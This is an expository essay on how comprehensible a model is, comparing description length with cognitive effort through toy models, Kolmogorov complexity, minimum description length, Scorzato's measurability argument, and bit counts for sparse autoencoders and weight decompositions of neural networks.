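# Measuring how comprehensible a model is: description length and cognitive effort

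## What does it mean for a model to be simple to understand?

A model is any procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Examples include a tax rule, an equation, a decision tree that a bank runs on loan applications, a search engine's ranking algorithm, and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. People who depend on a model often want it to be simple to understand, because they may have to check, correct or overrule it. "Simple to understand" has at least two meanings. It can mean that a short description captures the model, or that a person can grasp the model with little mental effort.

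A model can be simple to understand because its description is short or because understanding it takes little mental effort. Description length is the number of words, symbols, bits or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a description, so two people who count the same text in the same units get the same number. Mental effort is harder to measure because it depends on who is trying to understand the model, what they already know and what they want to do with it. Machine-learning researchers usually discuss both as interpretability, a word with no agreed definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a critical review of the field's vocabulary, Lipton (2016) found that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas.

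### Three small models

Three invented models, small enough to state in a few lines, make the differences easier to see.

Model A takes a positive whole number and applies one rule repeatedly: halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one. The output is yes if the starting number needs more than 100 steps to reach 1, and no otherwise. From 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is eight steps, so the output is no.

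Model B is a lookup table with 50 rows. Each row pairs an item number from 1 to 50 with a yes or no answer, for example to whether a shop will take the item back. The answers follow no pattern.

Model C is a points card with five statements about a patient. A clinic might use such a card to decide which patients to call in for advice about falls, though these points have not been medically validated. A nurse adds up the points for every statement that is true of the patient, and the output is yes if the total is 4 or more.

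| Statement | Points |
|---|---|
| Fell in the past year | 3 |
| Is over 75 | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Takes sleeping pills | 1 |
| Has poor eyesight | 1 |

### What a description can be about

A description can cover a model's assumptions, its internal steps or its outward behaviour, and its content and length depend on which it covers. Model C assumes, for example, that risks add up, so poor eyesight counts as much in someone who has just fallen as in someone who has not. Its internal steps are the addition and the comparison with 4. Its outward behaviour is the pattern of answers it gives, which one sentence can state for this card: yes for anyone who fell in the past year and has at least one other item, and yes for anyone over 75 with at least two of the last three. This natural-language description, meaning a statement in ordinary words, gives the right answer for all 32 possible combinations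 of items, but a reader could follow it without learning that the clinic adds anything up.

A shorter sentence, "Yes for anyone who fell in the past year", agrees with the card on 27 of the 32 combinations. The two sentences differ in fidelity, which is how closely someone could reproduce the model's outputs from the description alone. Comparing descriptions by length makes little sense unless they have about the same fidelity, because anyone can shorten a description by leaving things out.

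A model's internal steps and its outward behaviour can also take very different amounts of text to describe. Model A's steps fit in a sentence, but it is much harder to write a sentence that tells the reader which numbers produce a yes without making them work through the steps. Model B's only step is to look up the row, but describing its behaviour takes the whole table.

Describing a model learned from data also involves describing its training procedure. Lipton calls a model algorithmically transparent when people understand that procedure, as they do for linear models, where training provably reaches a single solution. This understanding can matter to an engineer who has to retrain the model, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what the model will do with the next patient.

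### What a person may have to do

Effort depends on the task as well as on the text. Someone may only have to read the description and follow it, or they may have to work out one case, such as the answer for a particular patient. They may have to predict the effect of a change, such as whether the answer would be different if this patient did not live alone. Or they may have to explain the whole model, which means saying in general which inputs lead to which outputs, and why. With Model B, working out one case only requires reading one row, but explaining the whole model is hopeless because the table has no pattern.

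A model's simulatability is how well a person can work out its output for a given input. Lipton describes a strict version, in which a person takes the input and the model's parameters and steps through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed to reach one answer. In a decision tree, the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the path from the root to one answer, so a large tree can still be quick to use. Lipton also doubts that any family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with very many inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

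*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard procedure for testing simulatability. The study gave people multiple-choice questions about a mathematical formula's output and counted the correct answers. It also asked how the formula behaves when one variable moves through an interval, which tests whether people can predict a change.

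Such tasks are tiring largely because working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at a given moment, has room for only a few things. Somebody who runs model A in their head has to remember the current number, the count of steps so far and the half-finished multiplication. Psychologists call the demand that material places on working memory cognitive load. Cognitive effort is how hard the person actually tries, and it can be much less than the load requires, as when a bored reader makes little attempt to follow a difficult page.

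People get around the limit partly by grouping pieces of information into chunks, each held in mind as one unit. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a proposal for how to evaluate interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) treat "cognitive chunks" as the basic units of an explanation. They expect chunks to vary with expertise. A clinician, for example, may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases. Similarly, model C might be five chunks for a newcomer and three for a nurse who sees the last three items as general frailty. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open how the number of chunks trades off against their kind. For example, they ask whether people can handle similar numbers of typical examples and single features, given that a typical example contains far more information.

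A schema is knowledge in long-term memory that lets a person treat a complex operation as one step. Most adults halve 82 in one step, while a child may need several. Chunks and schemas don't appear in a model's text, so we can't infer them from its length.

Someone who successfully learns how a system works forms a mental model, an internal picture of the system that they use to predict what it will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) bases an evaluation method on this idea. Participants study a set of images together with a classifier's outputs and some explanation of them, and then predict the classifier's outputs themselves. They will predict poorly if the explanation is clear but wrong, or if it is accurate but they cannot follow it. However, good predictions do not guarantee a correct mental model. A nurse who believes that a recent fall is enough on its own for a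 yes, but otherwise knows model C perfectly, will answer correctly for 31 of the 32 combinations. A test would expose the mistake only if it included the remaining combination.

### What the standard definitions require

The most-quoted definitions of interpretability describe different tasks. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and social scientists know about explanation, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This definition concerns a single decision. Miller also argues that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect to hear one or two causes out of many. A patient who asks why the clinic called her may be satisfied with "because you fell last year". To check that answer, she has to predict that the output would have changed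 to "no" without the fall, but she does not have to explain the whole card.

Doshi-Velez and Kim take interpretability to mean that a system can be explained or presented to people "in understandable terms". Taken literally, this requires only that a person can follow the description, and the definition doesn't specify what counts as understandable. The experiments they propose are more exact. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to produce the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change would make the model give a different one. They also suggest showing people two explanations and asking which is better, but this measures preference, and a person could choose one without understanding either.

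The third definition is the only one of the three that includes efficiency. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict" its results. The user must again work out single cases, but speed now counts as well as accuracy. The paper's method summarises a large set of images by selecting typical examples (prototypes) and unusual ones that the prototypes miss (criticisms). In a pilot study, participants assigned a new animal photograph to one of six groups. With prototypes and criticisms, they were right 87.5% of the time and took 1.37 minutes per question. With prototypes alone, they were right 75% of the time but took only 1.04 minutes. Only four people took part, too few to support conclusions about the method. The figures do illustrate a problem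 with the definition, which does not specify how much extra time a more accurate answer is worth.

Later citations of the definition tend to leave out efficiency. The chapter *Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning cites the same paper for "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". Model A would rate as fairly interpretable under that wording, because a model that takes a person an hour of careful arithmetic per case is as interpretable as one that takes five seconds, provided that people get the arithmetic right.

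A later definition also leaves out time, but is easier to apply. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. It treats this as separate from whether the model agrees with what the person already knows. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is perfectly comprehensible but conflicts with what people know about the weather.

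None of these definitions requires a person to explain the whole model. Lipton's strictest sense of transparency comes closest, since it requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once.

### Length as a stand-in for effort

The definitions above do not mention length either. Length comes in through an older idea, parsimony, the preference for the simpler of two theories that do equally well. *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models* (van Deemter, 2023) proposes judging natural language processing (NLP) models on parsimony as well as on performance and support from existing knowledge. It defines parsimony as a function of encoding length. If all the models are written in the same code, the one with the shorter encoding is more parsimonious. This approach is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length (MDL), two formal ways of measuring simplicity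 in bits.

The worked example compares two models of how speakers refer to things, such as by calling an object "the ball that is red". In the first, RSA-REG, speakers are efficient, in that they are more likely to mention a property the more objects in the scene it rules out. In the second, PRO, speakers also favour some properties for their own sake, and the model has a separate mechanism for saying more than necessary. RSA-REG fits in two equations, whereas PRO needs about a page of pseudo-code (a program written informally for human readers). Van Deemter therefore judges RSA-REG more parsimonious, although PRO's output was more like human speakers' in an earlier experiment.

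This comparison of lengths is rough because equations and pseudo-code are different notations. It also doesn't show which model is easier to grasp. A reader with the right schemas may understand two equations at a glance, while a reader without them might understand more from a page of step-by-step instructions. Van Deemter does not claim that the shorter model is easier to grasp, and the theory of scientific explanation behind the proposal, the philosopher Carl Hempel's, does not require an explanation to be intelligible to people.

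Other researchers do infer effort from size. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen supposedly interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They regard interpretability as impossible to compare directly across model families, so they measure it within each family by counting nonzero coefficients in linear models and nodes in decision trees. They write that these counts provide "bounds on the cognitive effort required to understand the models". They describe one algorithm's trees as more easily interpretable than another's because the more interpretable trees have fewer nodes. They did not test this claim with human participants, and they concede in their conclusion that no universally accepted measure of interpretability exists.

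Within a single family of models, it is plausible that smaller models are easier to understand, and a tree with five nodes is surely easier than one with five hundred. But Fürnkranz and colleagues quote a complaint by Michael Pazzani from 2000 that no study had shown people to find smaller models more comprehensible. Whether node count tracks effort also depends on the task. Billa and colleagues capped ordinary decision trees at a depth of 6, meaning at most six questions between the root and an answer. A full tree of that depth, with two branches at every question, has 127 nodes. A lopsided one, in which every question but the last leads either to an answer or to the next question, has 13. By node count, the full tree is almost ten times as demanding as the lopsided one, but a person who only has to work out one case never needs more than six questions with either tree.

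## How can the length of a description measure simplicity?

A node count can't compare a decision tree with an equation or a points card, because only the tree has nodes. Comparing models of every kind requires a unit that applies to all of them. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed using the length of a computer program. Solomonoff seems to have proposed it first, as Votsis notes in *Philosophy of Science and Information*, but most people now call the measure Kolmogorov complexity.

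### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. It is written K(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }, where s is the string, |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and U is a universal machine, which can run any program. A general-purpose programming language such as Python can serve as U. A program that prints "01" a million times needs little more than the pair "01" and the number of repetitions, which takes about 20 bits, although the output has two million symbols. The 50 answers of model B, the lookup table, have no pattern, so a program that prints them in an ordinary language like Python has to contain more or less the whole list.

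No general procedure can find the shortest program for every string. Aaronson points out in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that the length of the shortest program is therefore uncomputable, though still definable. In practice, people use the length of the shortest program found so far, and the true value may be lower.

The definition also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that |K₁(s) − K₂(s)| ≤ c for every string s. For example, putting a Python interpreter written in LISP (another programming language) in front of a short Python program gives a LISP program that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) remarks that the constant may be large, but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

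Even if a model's description length changes by at most a constant c between two languages, the choice of language can change which of two models has the shorter description. Suppose that c is 300 bits, and that model X takes 400 bits in one language and model Y takes 450. In the other language, X could take 100 to 700 bits and Y 150 to 750, so Y may be shorter. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the two lengths differ by more than 2c, here 600 bits. The problem remains for longer models, since two models of about ten million bits each can still differ by only 50.

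According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected description lengths in "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. But a short paragraph may contain only a few hundred bits in total. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) warns that the constant c is always large enough to produce very different values, especially for short strings. Researchers often estimate complexity with file-compression software, but according to *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) this does not work for strings of fewer than about 100 symbols, which is why psychologists seldom use it. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, adds that c has no upper limit if people may choose the language freely. Someone who dislikes a ranking can therefore look for a language that reverses it.

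### Paying for the model and for its exceptions

Minimum description length (MDL), which goes back to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, is the practical version of the idea. A researcher fixes a code and looks for the shortest description in that code, instead of searching through all possible programs. Two-part MDL minimises L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data D to someone who already has the model. A longer model that fits the data better increases the first part but shrinks the second, because it leaves fewer exceptions to list.

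Model C, the clinic's points card, is small enough to work through as an example. The data are its 32 answers, one for each combination of the five statements. Suppose the receiver already knows the statements and the order of the combinations. Without a model, the sender can list the answers in 32 bits, one per answer.

The sender could also use the rule "yes for anyone who fell in the past year". Identifying which of the five statements the rule uses takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The rule gets five answers wrong, so the sender must also give the number of exceptions (33 possibilities, from 0 to 32, or 5.0 bits) and identify them (201,376 ways to pick 5 from 32, or 17.6 bits).

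The third option is to send the card itself. If each statement can carry 0 to 3 points, the points for the five statements take 2 bits each, and a threshold between 1 and 8 takes another 3, for a total of 13 bits. The card has no exceptions, but the sender still needs 5.0 bits to say so.

| What the sender transmits | Bits for the model | Bits for the data, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
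| A plain list of answers | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| "Fell in the past year" plus exceptions | 2.3 | 22.7 | 25 |
| The full points card | 13 | 5 | 18 |

The card has the shortest total description under this code, but that depends on the code. If the code allows 0 to 15 points per statement and thresholds up to 64, the same card takes 26 bits and its total rises to 31, which is longer than the total for the one-statement rule. The result also depends on the amount of data. With answers for only ten patients, a plain list of the answers would take 10 bits, less than the 13 bits for the card alone.

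Solomonoff turned lengths like these into probabilities. His prior, the probability that a hypothesis has before anyone looks at the data, is 2⁻ᴸ for a program of length L bits. A program that is 10 bits shorter therefore starts out about a thousand times as probable, and if several programs can produce the same output, their probabilities add up. If L(M) is −log₂ P(M) and L(D|M) is −log₂ P(D|M), the model with the smallest total length, which MDL selects, also has the largest P(M) × P(D|M). By Bayes' theorem, it is then the most probable model given the data. Van Deemter suggests using Solomonoff's prior to compare the parsimony of language models.

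Philosophers dispute whether the prior gives any reason to believe that short hypotheses are true. Kelly counts the argument from the prior among those that beg the question, because the prior is built to favor short programs. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) likewise concludes that the prior cannot justify a preference for simplicity. A measure of comprehensibility need not depend on the answer, because a false model can be easy to understand.

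### Words, tokens and bits

Most people who want to understand a model will read sentences about it, and the length of a sentence can be measured in several ways. Counting words is the easiest, and anyone can check the result. But a word count depends on spelling conventions ("sleeping pills" is two words in English, while the German *Schlaftabletten* is one), and it treats "year" as being as long as the name of an obscure drug. Counting tokens partly corrects for rarity, because tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually keep common words whole and break rare ones into several pieces. Language models differ in how they split text, so a token count is only meaningful if the tokeniser is named.

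A third option is to count bits under a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The length of a text is then −log₂ of its probability, which equals the sum of −log₂ of each token's probability. If the language model gives "year" a probability of one half after "fell in the past", the word takes one bit. A surprising word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A code that treated all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as equally likely would use 15.6 bits for each.

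Which of two texts is shorter can depend on the count used. Replacing "sleeping pills" with "hypnotics" removes a word but probably adds bits, because the medical term is rarer. Counting bits is closest to the theory, since it treats the text as a message in an efficient code. It is also the hardest count to reproduce, because the result depends on the language model and the preceding text. A low bit count means only that the text was predictable. The word "not" may add few bits, but a reader who overlooks it will get every answer backwards.

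### What the text has to achieve, and for whom

These counts are meaningful only with a stated fidelity condition, which is the largest share of errors we accept. Of the two earlier sentences about model C, the full one takes 30 words and makes no errors, while the shorter one about falls takes nine and is wrong for 16% of the combinations. "Always yes" takes two words and is wrong for 41%. The length of model C could be any of these three, depending on the fidelity condition.

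Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, define description length for sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express the internal activity of a neural network as a small number of active features. It is the number of bits needed to send the features together with the instructions for turning them back into activity. The minimum description length is the smallest such number for which the loss stays below a tolerance ε. The tolerance matters because a description can be shorter simply by being less accurate. One autoencoder for GPT-2 needs 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending the network's activity directly, but they call the comparison slightly unfair because the autoencoder reproduces the activity only approximately.

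Fidelity also depends on which inputs it is measured on. The nine-word sentence gets five combinations wrong, and four of them describe people over 75 who haven't fallen but have at least two of the last three items on the card. A clinic for elderly patients may see such people every day, so the error there could be well above 16%. In a clinic that only sees people under 75, the sentence is wrong only for patients who have fallen and have no other item.

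The reader matters as well. The 30-word sentence works only for someone who has the card's list at hand, because it mentions "the last three" without naming them. For a nurse who knows the points by heart, "yes at 4 or more" is enough. A usable definition has to state both the reader and the permitted error:

L(M; R, e) = min { |t| : reader R, given only the text t, reproduces the outputs of M with error at most e }

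The length of a model is the length of the shortest text from which reader R can reproduce the model within error e. A study using this measure would also have to fix the inputs, the time allowed and whether R may use pen and paper.

The reader now plays the role of the universal machine U in Kolmogorov's definition, and changing readers is like changing programming languages. The interpreter corresponds to a text that teaches the second reader what the first one already knows. A sentence is enough for "hypnotics", but an equation in quantum mechanics could require a shelf of textbooks. That is far longer than the equation, so the invariance theorem is even less useful here than it is for programs.

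### A new word for the whole model

Another weakness of natural language as a measuring instrument is that people can add words to it. If someone names model B "Blorp", its table of 50 patternless rows has a one-word description. Every other model can also be given a one-word name, so all of them come out equally simple.

Votsis explains the problem with an example that the philosopher Elliott Sober adapted from an older puzzle. In English, the hypothesis that all emeralds are green is shorter than the hypothesis that they are green until some future date and blue from then on. But another language could have the word "grue" for things that are green before the date or blue after it, and "bleen" for things that are blue before it or green after it. In that language, the exact translation of the second hypothesis is "all emeralds are grue", which is shorter than the exact translation of the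 first, "all emeralds are grue until the date and bleen from then on".

The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given string, there is a machine on which that string has minimal complexity. Kelly extends the objection to the data. If a laboratory instrument records green as 0 and blue as 1, an unchanging emerald produces a constant string, but if the instrument records grue and bleen instead, the same emerald appears to change. Kelly argues that a preference that depends on such conventions can't be a guide to facts that don't depend on them.

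Votsis thinks the invariance theorem weakens the objection but does not remove it. One hypothesis may still have the shorter program in C while its rival has the shorter program in Pascal. Removing the objection would require a proof that one language is uniquely privileged, and nobody has one. But Votsis also observes that such conflicts matter much more to people who want simplicity to indicate truth than to people who only want convenient hypotheses. Someone measuring comprehensibility is in the second group, and the natural choice of language is the one the intended reader already knows.

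The count can then allow new words, as long as it includes their definitions. Suppose that a clinic's guidelines mention "patients over 75 who live alone and fell in the past year" ten times. The phrase has 12 words, so the ten mentions take 120. The guidelines could instead begin with "Let 'solos' mean patients over 75 who live alone and fell in the past year", which is 15 words, and then use the new word ten times, for a total of 25. The definition makes the text shorter from the second use on, when the total is 17 words with it and 24 without. If the phrase occurs only once, defining the word makes the text longer, 16 words instead of 12. Word counts don't show whether readers also find the shorter version easier, so that has to be tested in experiments.

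The saving is smaller when measured in bits under a language model. Once the model has seen the 12-word phrase, it will predict most of it the next time, so each repetition takes fewer bits than the first occurrence even though it has as many words.

Under this rule, introducing "Blorp" can only make the description longer, because the word appears once and its definition has to contain the whole table. The reader's starting vocabulary has to be fixed before anyone writes the description, as part of saying who the reader is. Otherwise, because words the reader already knows need no definition, someone could train the reader to recognise blorps beforehand and then claim a one-word description.

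### Scorzato's reply

The physicist Luigi Scorzato has tried to answer the objection without choosing a reader or a language. He first made this argument in *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014), starting from the point that a scientific theory has to be connected to measurements. If someone compresses a theory into the single symbol Σ, either people can measure Σ directly or the theory must include definitions that connect Σ to things they can measure, and those definitions count towards its length.

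In *Science and Illusions* (2016), Scorzato invents a professor, Lucky Furbetto, whose theory is Einstein's theory of gravity with one constant replaced by a quantity that changes over time. The theory fits every observation so far and even "predicts" some past lottery numbers. When critics complain that it is needlessly complicated, Furbetto replies that it consists of one short equation, Ξ = 0. To rule this out, Scorzato relies on the requirement that every direct measurement give a central value plus or minus a margin, with values close together for states of the world that the instrument can barely tell apart. Furbetto can't say what margin a measurement of Ξ would have, because almost identical states may correspond to wildly different values of Ξ.

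The 2014 paper works this out for a ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table. In ordinary coordinates, position and momentum, the laws of motion take about 35 characters, plus a few more for the shape of the table. The law shortens to "ξ = constant" if every point on the ball's path is given the coordinate ξ that the ball had at the start. But the ball's motion is chaotic, so two paths that start a millimetre apart soon separate completely. After a few bounces, the range of ξ that corresponds to a one-millimetre margin is scattered over many tiny, separate patches of the table, and no instrument can read all those patches as one value. A physicist could instead measure ordinary positions and translate them into ξ, but the translation formula grows with every bounce. Specifying how to measure ξ, directly or by translation, therefore makes the short law longer than the original one.

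Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, defines the epistemic complexity of a model as the minimal length, over all possible formulations in any language, of all the assumptions needed to derive the model's available results. These assumptions must include whatever makes the comparison with data measurable. Taking the minimum over all languages avoids having to choose one, and the measurability condition is meant to keep the minimum from shrinking to a single symbol. Scorzato roughly estimates the complexity of a typical scientific model at 100 to 10,000 characters, including the about ten background theories it relies on. He identifies interpretability with the inverse of this complexity because, in his view, a person needs to grasp only a model's assumptions.

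Neural networks require a separate argument because they use little or no physics, so their assumptions don't include chaotic billiards. Scorzato considers a network that sorts images into cats and dogs. The network becomes trivially short when written in terms of a coordinate that runs from 0 (certainly a cat) to 1 (certainly a dog). It reduces to one rule with one parameter: answer "cat" if the coordinate is below ½ and "dog" otherwise. Such a coordinate exists and is easy to find, because it is essentially what the network's last layer computes.

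Adversarial images rule out the one-parameter description. These are pictures with changes too small for a person to see that make a network switch from one confident answer to the other, so two images that look identical to any human observer can lie at opposite ends of the coordinate. Scorzato assumes that a measurable quantity cannot take confidently different values for data that nobody can tell apart. On that assumption, the coordinate is not measurable, and the description is not a legitimate formulation of the network.

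### How much the reply establishes

Scorzato acknowledges that he has proved only that "an easy, very concise, formulation is not measurable", and not that every short description of a network is unmeasurable. His result refutes the claim that a trivial formulation is always available, but it doesn't establish how complex any particular network is. The length of the best known formulation is only an upper limit on its complexity, because someone may find a shorter one, which Scorzato says would be a significant achievement. Comparing two models by their best known formulations could therefore rank them wrongly if people have worked harder on one than on the other.

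Physicists often read measurements off digital displays, but they have to include a model of the instrument among their assumptions. This seems to answer another possible objection, that the coordinate is easy to measure because we can run the network and read the number off the screen. Here the network is the instrument, so it has to be included too. Scorzato makes a similar point about using networks to discover useful features. Even if the features are just the output of the last layer, the network still counts towards the length. The same reasoning ruled out "Blorp".

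"Cat for cats and dog for dogs" is a seven-word description of a good classifier, and a person who reads it can reproduce nearly all of the network's answers on ordinary photographs. It fails on adversarial images, which the network and the reader label differently. The description therefore doesn't qualify under Scorzato's measure, which has to cover all the network's results, but it would qualify under a measure that specified the reader, covered only ordinary photographs and allowed an error of a few per cent.

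The reply is weakest for small models. Scorzato concedes in the 2014 paper that the reply does not settle the case of the emeralds, because people can measure grue as easily as green, or decide which of several curves through a set of points is simplest. He regards these as toy examples with too few consequences to resemble real theories. But a points card, a short list of rules and a lookup table also have few consequences. Suppose "blorp" now means any item for which model B answers yes. Nobody mistakes item 17 for item 18, so no invisible change can turn a blorp into something else, and the word passes the test that the cat-or-dog coordinate failed. "Yes for blorps" would then count as a complete description of a table without any pattern. A shop assistant would still have to memorize which of the 50 items are blorps, and the length of the description would not reflect any of that learning.

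## How long is a description of a neural network?

A description of a neural network can cover its weights, its activations on one input, the computation that turns that input into an output, or its behaviour over all inputs. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network calculates from an input. Even for a tiny network, these four descriptions have very different lengths.

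In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network used in chatbots, with 8,320 weights and about 16.8 million possible inputs.

| What the description covers | Length |
|---|---|
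| All the weights | 8,320 numbers (266,240 bits at 32 bits each) |
| The activations on one input, just before the output step | 32 numbers (1,024 bits) |
| The computation on one input | At least several thousand multiplications and additions |
| The behaviour, as a complete table | 16.8 million answers (about 101 million bits) |
| The behaviour, in words | "The largest of the four numbers" |

The six words in the last row are not quite accurate, because the networks get an average of 0.08% of inputs wrong, or about 13,400. If these mistakes follow no pattern, listing them with the network's wrong answers takes about 238,000 bits, nearly as many as the weights. This list would then make up almost the entire length of an exact description.

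### Sending the activations to a friend

To define description length for sparse autoencoders, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, along with a decoder that lists a vector for each feature. The friend adds up the active features' vectors, weighted by their strengths, and gets approximately the original activations. The best autoencoder needs the fewest total bits while keeping the error within a permitted limit.

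Describing the features for one token takes at most about L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for the strength of each, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to pick a feature out of a dictionary of D entries. The earlier figure of 1,405 bits per token for GPT-2 comes from 65 active features out of 25,000, with 7 bits for each strength, or 65 × (7 + 14.6). The 5,376 bits for sending the activity directly come from 768 activations at 7 bits each.

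Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of these figures because the sender transmits it only once. But its 25,000 vectors of 768 numbers take 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, so the autoencoder shortens the total description only after about 34,000 tokens. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) leaves its bits out entirely, by treating the decoder as agreed between sender and receiver in advance. That makes sense for two computers, but for a person the decoder is like a list of newly invented words, whose definitions count towards the length.

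Engineers usually train sparse autoencoders to keep the reconstruction error low and the number of active features small. Minimizing active features alone would lead to absurdly wide dictionaries, because only one feature needs to be active if the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text. For GPT-2 and texts of 128 tokens, that means about 10⁶⁰² entries, and the autoencoder becomes a lookup table. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this scheme needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits by log₂ D, where their formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405 but well below the number needed to send the activations directly. The feature bits alone therefore understate how bad the lookup table is, because they leave out the decoder, which is too large to ever transmit.

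The researchers also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, training autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned dots or small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with few active features learned something close to whole digits memorised from the data. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by looking at them and did not test whether other people understood them better.

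Counting active features and counting bits can favour different dictionaries. Suppose that features A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. With one dictionary entry for each, one feature is active on average and the description takes 2 bits. Now add a third entry for "A and B together", so that no two entries are ever active at once. The average number of active features falls to 0.75, but the description grows to 2.4 bits because it must now cover three entries. An autoencoder that minimises only the number of active features would still add the third entry. Researchers call this feature splitting, and in language models it has produced dozens of separate features for the letter P in different contexts. Description length favours the combined entry only when A and B occur together often enough. If they always occur together, a single combined entry reduces the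 description from 2 bits to 1.

Compression is not sufficient for interpretability, and Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that they call independent additivity. The explanation of several active features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

The words "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" work this way, since a reader who knows each one can understand "big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a reader would have to learn how features change one another's meaning. A dictionary of 25,000 features has 312 million pairs, far more than anyone can learn. The requirement reflects a limit of human memory and has to be added to the definition separately, because the bit count doesn't enforce it.

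Some groups of features belong together. Every bird is an animal, so a sender can save bits by reporting "bird" only when "animal" is active. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to DINOv3, an image model, by grouping features into blocks that switch on as a unit. In one block for a rabbit's face, different positions correspond to the eyes and the nose. Choosing the block size by reconstruction error alone would lead to ever larger blocks, so they used description length instead. All three versions of their method described the activations more compactly than ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. A reader can still study each block separately, but has to understand its dimensions together. The bit count doesn't measure whether one four-dimensional concept is easier for a person to understand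 than four simple ones.

### Describing the weights

Activations are the results of a network's computation, and they show little about how the network produced them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting up the weights instead, to minimise what it calls mechanistic description length. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters.

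The decomposition split the model's 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which 9,972 had any effect. Two lists of numbers specify each piece, one for the activation pattern it responds to and one for what it adds in response. On average, 205 pieces matter at each position in a text. Identifying them takes about 1,440 bits, but the reader also needs the pieces themselves, which contain at least 315,000 numbers. That is still only 1 to 3% of the 28 million numbers in the original matrices.

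A piece matters for a given token if removing some or all of it would change the network's output. This condition isn't enough, because someone could invent a separate piece for every input and tune it to reproduce the right output. Only one piece would matter each time, but the collection would again be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the network. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when they remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, including combinations an algorithm picks to do as much damage as possible. Their result only partly meets this requirement. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's predictions had shifted moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. After 320 steps they had shifted by 40.2, so the model no longer behaved like the original at all.

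The short description also loses accuracy. When the model ran with only the pieces that had some importance at each position, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. With all the pieces switched on, it did about as well as the original had after 82%.

Even a perfect decomposition would be a short description of the weights, while the aim is to understand the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues call the first "merely a proxy measure" for the second. The two can differ widely, as in Model A, where the halve-or-triple rule takes one sentence to state but 111 steps to run from 27. In a network, a piece with a short description can also do several unrelated jobs. Some of the pieces Bushnaq and colleagues found seemed to take part in two different computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was strongly positive or strongly negative. In a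 theoretical example, eight separate circuits add up to a single piece whose description is no longer than that of any one circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising pieces that matter on many inputs, but they have no reason to think this penalty is the best one. There is still no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

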